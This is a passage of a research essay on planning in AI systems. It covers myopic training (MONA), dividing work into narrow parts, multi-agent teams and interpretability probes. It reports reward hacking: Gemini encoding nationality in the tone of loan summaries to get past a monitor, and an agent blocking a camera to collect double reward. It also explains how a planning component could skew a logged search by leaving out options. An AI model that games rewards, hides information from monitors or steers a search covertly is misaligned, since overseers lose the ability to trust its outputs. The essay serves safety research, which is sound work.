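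The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent coordinates several steps to earn a high reward in an unintended way. In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash handled loan applications in two steps. It summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. In the data Farquhar and colleagues constructed, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 point and the other lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

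With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also reinforced the summary that came before it. The model scored above 0.4 by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that she had "very little disposable income". A monitor that penalised references to nationality was almost never triggered.

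With MONA, training gave the summary no credit for the later decision. The model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions. But these tests measured behaviour, not internal plans. The ordinary model may have written slanted summaries because training had reinforced them, without working out how they would affect the decision. MONA removes the reward for slanting summaries to influence the decision, whether or not the model plans to do so.

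The source of the approval matters. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make a decision from each summary and used the reward from that decision as the approval. The slanted summaries came back, because the fixed model also responded to their tone. Approval that depends on real outcomes can again reward a model for the later effects of its actions.

### The cost of borrowed foresight

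An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it learns only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move badly. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

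The MONA paper studied the trade-off in how far ahead training looks, using a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed training that looked several steps ahead to do the task well. If training looked too far ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. MONA could also remove the cheating from an agent that always cheated at first.

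Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues released from this experiment. The agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Those results relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with small trained classifiers, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails also has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer keeps MONA safe.

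### Look-ahead that helps immediately

Even perfectly myopic training can reward look-ahead if it improves the current step. A language model that anticipates "accountant" is better at predicting "an", so correcting its errors at "an" is enough to teach it to look ahead, and myopic training would still make that correction. Myopic training should do more to discourage a model from choosing a rhyme at the line break, since the rhyme matters mostly for a word much later. The small transformers that learned to search graphs are a clearer example of look-ahead that improves the current step, since training corrected each of their answers immediately.

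An overseer's foresight can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best possible long-term behaviour if the approval for each action equals the reward that a perfect agent would go on to earn. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval, but to predict that approval in an unfamiliar situation, it may have to work out the same consequences as the overseer. Similarly, the chess network Leela learned to look ahead by training on search results for single positions. The theorem that agents with only immediate goals need no world model therefore offers little reassurance here, because the agent's immediate goal is to satisfy an overseer who considers the distant future.

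In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents "whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict", so MONA is not meant to eliminate plans. If an agent learns to imitate the overseer's foresight, its plans should lead toward things the overseer would approve of. That is safer than an unrestricted search for reward, provided the agent has learned what the overseer values and not just how to make an action look good.

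The method also allows planning within a step. In the loan experiment, one step was a whole summary, and its score reinforced all the tokens in it, so the model could still benefit from planning the end of a summary while writing the beginning. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough that an agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous in one step, which could severely restrict a very capable agent.

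Gemini had been through ordinary training before these experiments began. Any planning ability it had acquired could survive, since MONA only stops rewarding the use of that ability across steps. Farquhar and colleagues say the method isn't guaranteed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent might start on such a strategy by accident because the first part looks good in the short term, or it might pursue a goal left over from earlier training.

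A better test would be to train two identical language models from scratch, one of them myopically, and look for plans in both. The myopic model should still prepare for "an", and perhaps for a short closing phrase that leads to a rhyme, but it should be less likely to store the rhyme at the line break. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues ran these tests. Their myopic models had higher losses, which shows that preparation was useful, but not how much of it was planning.

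## Can a large job be divided into parts that do not plan?

Developers could divide a large job among several components and give each one a task too narrow for planning to be useful. If that worked, the system could handle the whole job without any of its networks working out future steps. Myopic training instead keeps the job whole and changes how each step is scored.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested training many separate AI services on highly restricted tasks to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Together, these services might offer everything a single general-purpose system could, and still compete with one.

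### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services. Each service performs one kind of bounded task, such as translating a text. Some services coordinate others and some develop new ones, so the collection can cover more and more tasks without any single system doing everything.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed limiting the variety in training, whereas Drexler proposed limiting goals. Drexler thought a translation service should learn from as much text as possible, because a good translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology. Such a service has one goal, and its job ends with each text, but it meets an enormous variety of situations. It could also plan within a text, as some language models do when they choose a rhyme before writing the line.

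Drexler wanted to avoid a single agent that pursues broad goals in the world, not to eliminate planning. In one example, a system designs engineering products. One component talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and the core searches for a design by generating candidates, simulating them and scoring the results. Unlike an agent with broad goals, this service finishes when it delivers a design. If programmers write the loop that generates and tests designs, they can also inspect the search.

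Drexler also argues that training a service for efficiency discourages computation that doesn't help with its task. This is a reason to expect a component not to plan, but only if planning wouldn't help with its task.

### Dividing work to make it checkable

Factored cognition and process supervision also divide work into small parts, but mainly so that people can check it. In factored cognition, people or models split a hard question into smaller ones, answer each with little knowledge of the rest, and combine the answers. In process supervision, a model is trained on scores for each step of its reasoning instead of only for its final answer.

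*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a similar division for debates between AI systems. A problem qualifies if some fixed procedure can turn correct answers to its parts into a correct answer to the whole. Each part can be divided again. Dividing every part into three, ten times over, produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 smallest parts. A good debate should settle the answer without checking most of them.

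This scheme doesn't limit how a model answers a part, so the model could search internally as long as someone can check the result. Like MONA, process supervision can even encourage look-ahead if the supervisor scores a step by what it leads to.

### Dividing Sokoban

Networks that play the whole of Sokoban learn to plan, so the game is a useful test of how much planning a division can remove. Imagine a system with four parts:

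- a checker decides whether a move is legal;
- a mover carries out one instruction, such as "push right", and produces the new board;
- a route-finder works out how to get one box to one target, treating the other boxes as walls;
- an assigner decides which box goes to which target, and in what order.

The checker only needs the contents of the next square and the one beyond it. Each is a wall, a box or free space, so a table with nine entries is enough. The mover needs a world model, because it has to predict what a move does to the board. But it doesn't choose the move, so looking further ahead wouldn't help it, even though a wrong push can ruin the level.

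The route-finder has to look ahead, because the direct route may trap the box in a corner, but its task is much smaller than the whole game. In an open eight-by-eight area, one box and the player have 64 × 63 = 4,032 arrangements, compared with about 38 million for four boxes and the player. A programmer could write an ordinary search over those 4,032 arrangements, so this part doesn't need a network. If developers trained one anyway, it might well learn to search, as small transformers did on graphs.

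The assigner chooses from 576 answers, because there are 24 ways to pair four boxes with four targets and 24 orders in which to deliver them. This seems to be the simplest job, but a wrong choice may not become apparent until much later. In this invented level, A and B are boxes, T marks a target and P is the player. Walls surround the level.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    .  A  .  T  .
2    .  .  .  B  .
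3    .  .  .  P  .
4    .  .  .  T  .
```

The player can get B onto d1 with one push, but getting it to d4 takes a walk around the box and two pushes, so a rule that picks the nearest target would choose d1. Two boxes would then be stuck in the top row, which has only one target, and the level would be unsolvable. The assigner therefore has to send B to d4 and A to d1.

It could avoid this mistake by running the route-finder on every pairing in advance, which would show that A can't reach d4. But each result holds only while the other boxes stay where they are. If A goes to d1 first, it occupies the square where the player has to stand to push B straight down. In this level the player can still get B to d4 by a detour, but a tighter level might not have one.

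The assigner has to work out what the board will look like after each delivery. This is the original dead-end problem with fewer, larger steps. It is even harder in levels where the player has to move one box partway, then another, and then return to the first.

| Part | Variety of situations | Goals | Horizon | Can mistakes be undone? | Look-ahead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Nine cases | One | None | Yes, by checking again | None |
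| Mover | Many boards, with small local changes | One instruction at a time | One move | Not always, but it has no choice to make | None |
| Route-finder | Thousands of arrangements per layout | One box and one target at a time | Up to dozens of moves | Often not | The route of one box |
| Assigner | Every layout | One | The whole level | Often not | How each delivery affects the others |

### When a part has no reason to plan

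Suppose a part receives an input *x* and chooses an output *a*. Let *r*(*x*, *a*) measure how good the immediate result is, and *V*(*x*, *a*) how well the rest of the job can then go. The best output is the one with the highest

*r*(*x*, *a*) + *V*(*x*, *a*).

The part can ignore the future if, for every input, the output with the highest *r* is also the best overall. The mover meets this condition because its instruction already determines the right output. The assigner does not, because sending B to d1 immediately puts a box on a target but leaves no way to finish the level.

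A part therefore needs a short horizon, meaning that its immediate result shows whether its output was right. Correcting the output immediately during training isn't enough, since the transformers that learned to search graphs were also trained that way.

A part must also not be free to make choices that later parts depend on. Suppose a target lies in a doorway between two rooms. The route-finder could push a box onto it from either side, and the two routes might be equally short. But the choice of side determines which room the player ends up in, and the remaining boxes may all be in one of them. The designers could tell the route-finder which side to use, but someone would first have to work that out.

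Finally, if the training answers reflect a planner's choices, the input must include those choices. A mover that is given an instruction only has to follow it, but one that learned by copying an expert's next push without seeing any instruction would have to work out where the expert was going. The chess network Leela learned to look ahead in much this way, by training on search results.

These conditions remove the reward for planning but, as with MONA, a network might still plan because of its earlier training.

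### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took division to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

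Their system, MAKER, called a language model separately for every move. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a rule for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the new position. The rule is simple:

- if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise;
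- if it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Someone who didn't know this rule would have to work out how to free the largest disk, which moves only once, about half a million moves into the solution. With the rule, the right move depends only on the current position and the previous move. MAKER's parts therefore meet the conditions for not needing to plan.

The researchers supplied the rule, although they say language models usually produce the same one when asked for a strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from their company, Cognizant, describes MAKER as executing a known plan and presents dividing up the planning as the next step.

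Even with the rule, the model made mistakes. The estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* put its error rate at 0.22% per move, or about one error in 455 moves. MAKER therefore asked for each move several times and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If *p* is the chance that one response is correct, *k* is the required lead and *s* is the number of moves, the chance of a perfect solution is

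(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

This assumes that errors are independent and that there is only one alternative to the correct answer. With an error rate of 0.22%, a lead of two votes would give a 0.6% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give a 98.9% chance.

MAKER also discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to contain confused reasoning. It then solved the puzzle without an error. The hardest move took 18 rounds of voting, and in the published wrong answers for that move, the model had misread which disk was at the top of a peg.

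The researchers projected that the full run would cost about $3,500 with GPT-4.1 mini. The reasoning model o3-mini had a slightly lower error rate, 0.18%, but would have cost about $9,400. By their formulas, achieving the same reliability with 1,000 moves per call to GPT-4.1 mini would have cost about six times as much. With 10,000 moves per call, the cost would have been more than two billion times as high, because hardly any response would get the whole sequence right.

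Meyerson and colleagues also let models divide the work themselves in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Some model calls repeatedly split a problem in two, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the smallest parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and reached the researchers' target of 95% on six-digit problems. This is progress toward splitting up jobs automatically, but multiplication can be broken into small steps by a standard method taught in school, and most large jobs have no such method.

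### When single steps are too small

The same approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests it on Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers must swap sides along a row with one empty space. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13.

They also put a strategy in the prompt, telling the model to make any legal move that doesn't lead to one of a few losing patterns. This strategy already requires looking one move ahead, since the model has to consider the position a move would produce before choosing it.

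When OpenAI's o4-mini received one move at a time, it never solved the puzzle at *n* = 13, even with voting. It was reliable on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. It usually gave the same wrong answer on those moves, so adding votes made that answer more likely to win.

When the first votes disagree, the researchers' method, LEAD, has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The overlapping predictions then provide votes on the current move.

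| Method (o4-mini) | Solved, *n* = 11 | Solved, *n* = 12 | Solved, *n* = 13 | Tokens per attempt, *n* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| One move at a time, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

In most of its errors, o4-mini picked the right move but left a checker out of a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new board. These results are therefore weak evidence that the hard moves require planning. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent such errors.

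Starting earlier seems to help a model get past such positions. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at *n* = 15 right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini, combining the overlapping predictions mattered more than the look-ahead. At *n* = 13, removing the look-ahead cut success from 76% to 28%, while not combining the predictions cut it to zero.

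So the experiment is good evidence that a part can be too small to be reliable, but only weak evidence that a part needs to plan. In addition, the look-ahead was in the model's written output, where a monitor could read it.

### Jobs that divide well and jobs that resist

A divided system has to compete with a single model that does the whole job. Drexler argues that it can, because human organisations already achieve more than any individual by dividing work among specialists. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so different people, or different networks, can learn them separately with little loss.

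Drexler also cites a translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts became specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles, which shows that specialisation is useful even within one task. But they were trained together and could adapt to one another, so this example is weaker evidence about components that developers train separately.

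MAKER shows that division can make a small, cheap model far more reliable. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) also reports a score of 100% on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on Android phones. Its system divides the work among several agents so that no single model has to keep track of the plan, the screen and the history of actions at once. However, one of those agents is a planner, so the result supports dividing the work but not removing the planning.

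Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no suitable division, or none that anyone could find in a reasonable time. Advanced mathematics is a good place to look for such a problem. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes using an AI agent to turn a proof into a form that a computer can check. The agent could prove a clearly stated smaller result and split one that was too large. But a person had to judge where to divide the proof, which approach the existing library of proofs could support, and when to abandon an approach. The paper presents this as a limit of one system at one time, in a field where systems are improving quickly.

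*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a later system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, already uses a model to divide an approved strategy into subproblems and list which ones depend on which. But the model is told to make each subproblem nontrivial and mathematically meaningful and to avoid tiny bookkeeping steps, which is almost the opposite of MAKER's approach. A component that receives such a subproblem still has to work out how to prove it, so its horizon isn't short.

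Towers of Hanoi divides so well because someone had already found a rule that makes every move a local decision. In research, whoever divides the job has to find such a rule first, and that may be most of the work.

These studies measured whether the components' outputs were right. None looked inside the components for planning, so they can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini only followed the rule or also represented later moves. OpenAI hasn't released that model's weights, but it has released those of gpt-oss-20B, which Meyerson and colleagues estimated could solve the same puzzle for about $1,700. Researchers could give this model MAKER's prompts and study its activations. Since the rule makes later moves predictable whether or not the model plans, they would have to change the model's representation of a later move and see whether its current move changed too.

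## Does planning return through general-purpose parts or through the whole system?

The language model in MAKER had a task so narrow that planning would not help, but it had been trained on text about almost every subject. A narrow prompt does not change a model's weights, so the model may still be able to plan.

A divided system could also plan when none of its parts does, because the output of one part becomes the input of another.

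### Why not train a narrow part from scratch?

Developers could avoid general-purpose models by training each part only on its own task, but some narrow skills are very hard to learn that way. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They picked four groups of four bits from a 64-bit string. In each simple task, the network had to give the parity of one group, and in a combined task it had to give the parity of all 16 bits. They did not tell the network which bits belonged to which group.

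None of the 40 networks that trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. The likely reason is that a network can first learn the parity of each group and then combine the results. For example, if three groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd. The last step then involves four values instead of 16 unknown bits.

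The simple tasks were steps toward the combined one, so the experiment doesn't show that a narrow skill needs practice in unrelated subjects. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Even for language, *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports that a small amount of joint training on all subjects is enough before developers copy the model and train each copy on one subject. Each specialist still starts as a general model, though a less developed one.

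### Cutting a general model down

Developers can also start with a general model and try to remove what a part doesn't need. They can prune the model, which deletes pieces of the network such as individual neurons, or distill it, which trains another network to imitate its outputs.

Michaud and colleagues pruned a small network that had learned two composite tasks, keeping the neurons that mattered most for one of them. Even when they pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, a little retraining often restored some of the network's ability on the other task, because the network had spread both tasks over the same neurons. When they trained the network further on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero, they could not recover the other task at any level of pruning.

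They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning and retraining produced a better Python model than distillation or training from scratch. But once retraining had repaired the damage, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that contributed least to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so we don't know whether these small, competent models were also narrow.

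A low score after pruning doesn't answer the question either. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two of the 16 blocks of layers in the instruction-following version of the same model. The pruned model kept 7% of its mathematics score and none of its score for calling software functions. After retraining on a million tokens, its scores on six abilities averaged about 83% of their original values. The retraining examples covered those abilities, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

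### Does narrow fine-tuning remove abilities or hide them?

Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training, usually on a narrower set of examples. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of the second stage, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. If French text returned to the training data before this deterioration began, the model recovered the language at once.

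Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why the two changes happen at different speeds. Each training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, *η*. If every step pushes in the same direction, the weight moves a distance *d* in about *d*/*η* steps. Random pushes mostly cancel, so the same distance takes about (*d*/*η*)² steps. With *η* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.1, that is 100 steps compared with 10,000. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that the time the model took to stop using the deleted grammar rules scaled with 1/*η*, while the time it took to lose its representations of them scaled with 1/*η*². Training was pushing the model to stop using the rules, but only accumulated noise was erasing its representations of them.

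If planning behaves like these rules, a part might stop planning early in narrow fine-tuning but keep the ability for a long time. The evidence for large models is thinner, since Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in two code-writing models, but only in limited cases. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) attribute much of the damage from fine-tuning to noise. By filtering the changes in the models' weights, they recovered about 81% of the performance the models had lost on other tasks. However, their method needs the original weights, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models had kept the abilities by themselves.

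Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs almost matched, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though only one has a hidden ability.

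Pruning a general model is an efficient way to get a competent specialist, but it can preserve abilities that the specialist doesn't need. Distilling the model into a new network carries over fewer of those abilities but takes more computation. Lee and colleagues compromised by adding noise to the old weights before distillation. The strongest version matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data in resisting relearning, and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

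None of these studies tested whether internal planning survived. Planning may be harder to remove than Korean, because researchers can collect Korean texts but can't easily collect the examples on which a model plans. If Hanna and Ameisen are right that language models learn planning piecemeal, there is also no single planning ability to remove. Distillation could even pass planning on, because looking ahead helps a student model match a planner's choices, as it did for Leela.

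A general model may not plan when it is used in a narrow role. Language models seem to prepare for distant words mainly where the text requires it, and MAKER's rule makes that preparation unnecessary. The model still has the ability to plan, which matters most when the rule fails or the input is unusual.

### A search made of parts that don't search

Suppose the robot at the junction has three components:

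- a proposer lists the moves available at a given place;
- a predictor names the place that a move leads to;
- a selector rates a place by its straight-line distance from the charger.

A short program passes each predicted place back to the proposer for a fixed number of steps. The robot then takes the first move of whichever route ends nearest the charger. The right-hand corridor heads toward the charger but ends at a locked door, while the left-hand one leads there through a stairwell and a hall. The robot can also wait where it is. With invented distances, the program would choose as follows:

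| Steps ahead | Best place by going right | Best place by going left | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor, 5 metres away | Stairwell, 9 metres away | Right |
| 2 | Locked door, 2 metres away | Hall, 6 metres away | Right |
| 3 | Locked door, 2 metres away | Charger, 0 metres away | Left |

The proposer and predictor handle one move at a time, and the selector is given one place at a time, so none of their tasks requires planning. But the whole program searches, because it generates several courses of action and compares them. Changing one number from 2 to 3 makes the robot avoid the locked door, even though its components stay the same.

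Developers already build systems like this on purpose. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), separate language-model modules propose actions, predict their results and rate them, together carrying out a tree search. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) does much the same by calling one model in three different ways. A similar loop could form unintentionally if a coordinator could repeatedly call one service that suggests actions, another that forecasts their effects and a third that ranks the forecasts.

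The coordinator may also plan. In Sokoban, the component that assigned boxes to targets had to work out how each delivery would affect the next. If a language model does that job, some of the planning may happen in its activations.

### What teams of agents do together

Parts working together can also produce a result that none of them was aiming for. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services. A group could finish all eight jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although in two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way. Agents that react alike to the same number tend to crowd into one service, an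 effect that can't be seen by studying one agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating only the 27 patients needed to catch 95% of cases would cost $1,445 per patient.

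Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour when working alone was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a team.

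The programmers often did what a narrow assignment asks and stayed within their own modules. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted statistically for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. (This is a correlation, and the same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.)

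Reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one programming agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This gave that agent a much broader task, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent planning by keeping every task narrow.

Good rules can sometimes replace a coordinator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user but sharing a resource, with a single coordinator that served everyone. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. In a fully booked clinic, teams found timely appointments for urgent patients, and new ones for the patients they displaced, 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3%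 for the coordinator. Somebody had to find the right rules first, as with MAKER, but when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams reached 95.3%.

Both studies of teams measured behaviour and did not look for internal planning. They show that a system can behave differently from its parts, but the teams mostly failed because they coordinated poorly. The studies are therefore weak evidence that agents working together develop a shared plan.

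### Is planning safer when people can read it?

Planning that returns through a coordinator or a loop can still be an improvement, because developers can record it. In the robot's loop, they can log every proposed move, predicted place and rating, and limit how many steps ahead the program looks. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tree search around a language model as an interpretable way to plan. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* could exchange information only through messages and shared files, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the transcripts to find where responsibility had lapsed, which would have been far harder to do from activations.

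But a log records what each part produced, not how. A proposer with its own plan could therefore steer the whole search by leaving out moves. If the robot's proposer never lists the left-hand corridor, for example, the log will show a fair comparison of the remaining moves.

Messages can also be false. In *Worse Together*, agents arranged group meals and trips, and at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person in 58% of team episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. A language model made these judgements, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check them against human ones. They also did not show that the agents meant to deceive anyone, but a monitor still can't assume such messages are true.

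The amount of text is another obstacle. Running 74 of the scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens. Much of that is probably the same text read repeatedly, but developers would still need automated monitors to check it.

Restricting the messages that parts can send makes monitoring easier, because a part that can return only a move in a fixed format can pass on little else. This may also help the system work, since Anthropic finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they treat one another as long-lived peers.

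### Training the parts together

The boundaries between parts may not last if developers train the whole system on its final result. Suppose they reward all three of the robot's components whenever it reaches the charger, but the loop still looks only two steps ahead. An accurate predictor would send the robot to the locked door, while one that mislabeled the hall as the charger would send it left and earn the reward. To do this reliably in new buildings, the predictor would need to work out which routes lead to the charger, so training would now favor planning in a part whose task was one move long. Something similar happened in the loan experiment, where rewarding the final decision taught Gemini to slip information about nationality into its summaries.

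Developers could prevent this by training the predictor only on whether its predictions come true, but they may be reluctant to when teams perform worse than single agents. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the wider system, including other agents and their users. This would broaden every agent's task.

However, keeping parts separate does not always reduce performance much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network a shared core and a small removable module for each of several topics. Training on a topic's texts always updated that topic's module but only sometimes updated the core. Updating the core more often improved the network's performance on the topic but made the topic harder to remove.

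In a test on children's stories, these texts updated the core 30% of the time. With a topic's module in place, the network predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary network that had completed 95% of its training. When the researchers removed one topic's module, the network predicted stories on that topic only as well as an ordinary network 61% of the way through training, close to the 65% for a network that had never trained on the topic. However, these modules separate subjects, while a system without planning would have to separate the steps of a job, and the best choice for each part may depend on what the other parts do next.

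## How can one tell whether a component plans, and toward what goal?

Suppose rewarding the robot's three components together has turned its predictor into a planner. The developers might notice only that the predictor gives a few wrong answers, such as calling the hall the charger. They would have to look inside the network to find out whether planning produced these answers.

### Testing one component

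Bush and colleagues began their study of the Sokoban agent by deciding what a plan would contain. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mainly on the squares next to it, so they expected the agent to store its plan one square at a time. Similarly, the robot's developers could guess that the predictor's activations record, for each place in the building, which exit leads to the charger.

Researchers could then train a probe to read these exits from the activations, and compare it with a probe trained on the predictor's input. Both probes should be too simple to find the routes themselves; the main Sokoban probes, for example, had only 160 weights.

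Next, the developers would alter the plan by making the predictor represent the hall as a dead end. The predictor should then stop calling the hall the charger, while its answers about rooms on other routes stay the same. A random change of the same size should have much less effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends working out such predictions in advance, because an effect by itself shows that a component matters but not what it does.

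If the predictor can run its layers repeatedly, the developers can also give it more time before it answers. Finally, they would repeat the tests in unfamiliar buildings. Bush and colleagues tested the network on Sokoban levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared or vanished partway through, and without a player. In the examples they published, the network still formed plans.

| Test | Result that supports planning | Result that counts against it | Other explanations for a positive result |
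|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the plan | The probe does much better on the activations than on the input | It does no better | The network holds the information but doesn't use it |
| Alter the plan | Behaviour follows the new plan for several steps | Behaviour stays the same, or random changes work as well | The change acts directly on the next output |
| Allow more computation | The plan becomes more accurate and performance improves | Neither improves | Heuristics also benefit from extra time |
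| Try unfamiliar cases | The plan fits the new layout and guides behaviour | The plan fits only familiar layouts | A large set of heuristics happens to cover the new cases |

Altering the plan deserves the most weight, since it is the only test that shows whether the network acts on what the probe reads.

### Information that goes unused

Probes can easily suggest a plan where there is none. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict, from the end of a prompt, which animal a language model would mention in its next sentence. For two Qwen-3 models, the probes scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from another prompt. The models switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, so they mostly weren't using the information the probes detected. Most of the models Ma and Rui tested likewise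 encoded a rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

Some researchers count readable information about later text as planning by definition. For example, *ParaScopes* (2025) says a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it. By that standard, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would be planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) is more careful and separately tests whether future events in a story are readable and whether steering changes which events the model writes.

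The choice of baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20B walk through grids one move at a time. They trained a decoder to read its next ten moves from its activations, and the best version got the first five all correct 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose the goal is up and to the right. In an open grid, a decoder that knew only this could guess between two directions at each step and get all five right about 3% of the time. A decoder trained on the grid itself would be a fairer comparison. (Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the grid by itself.)

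Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at the positions where they had decoded the plan did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. The model may not have used the decoded plan, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

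### Plans that a test can miss

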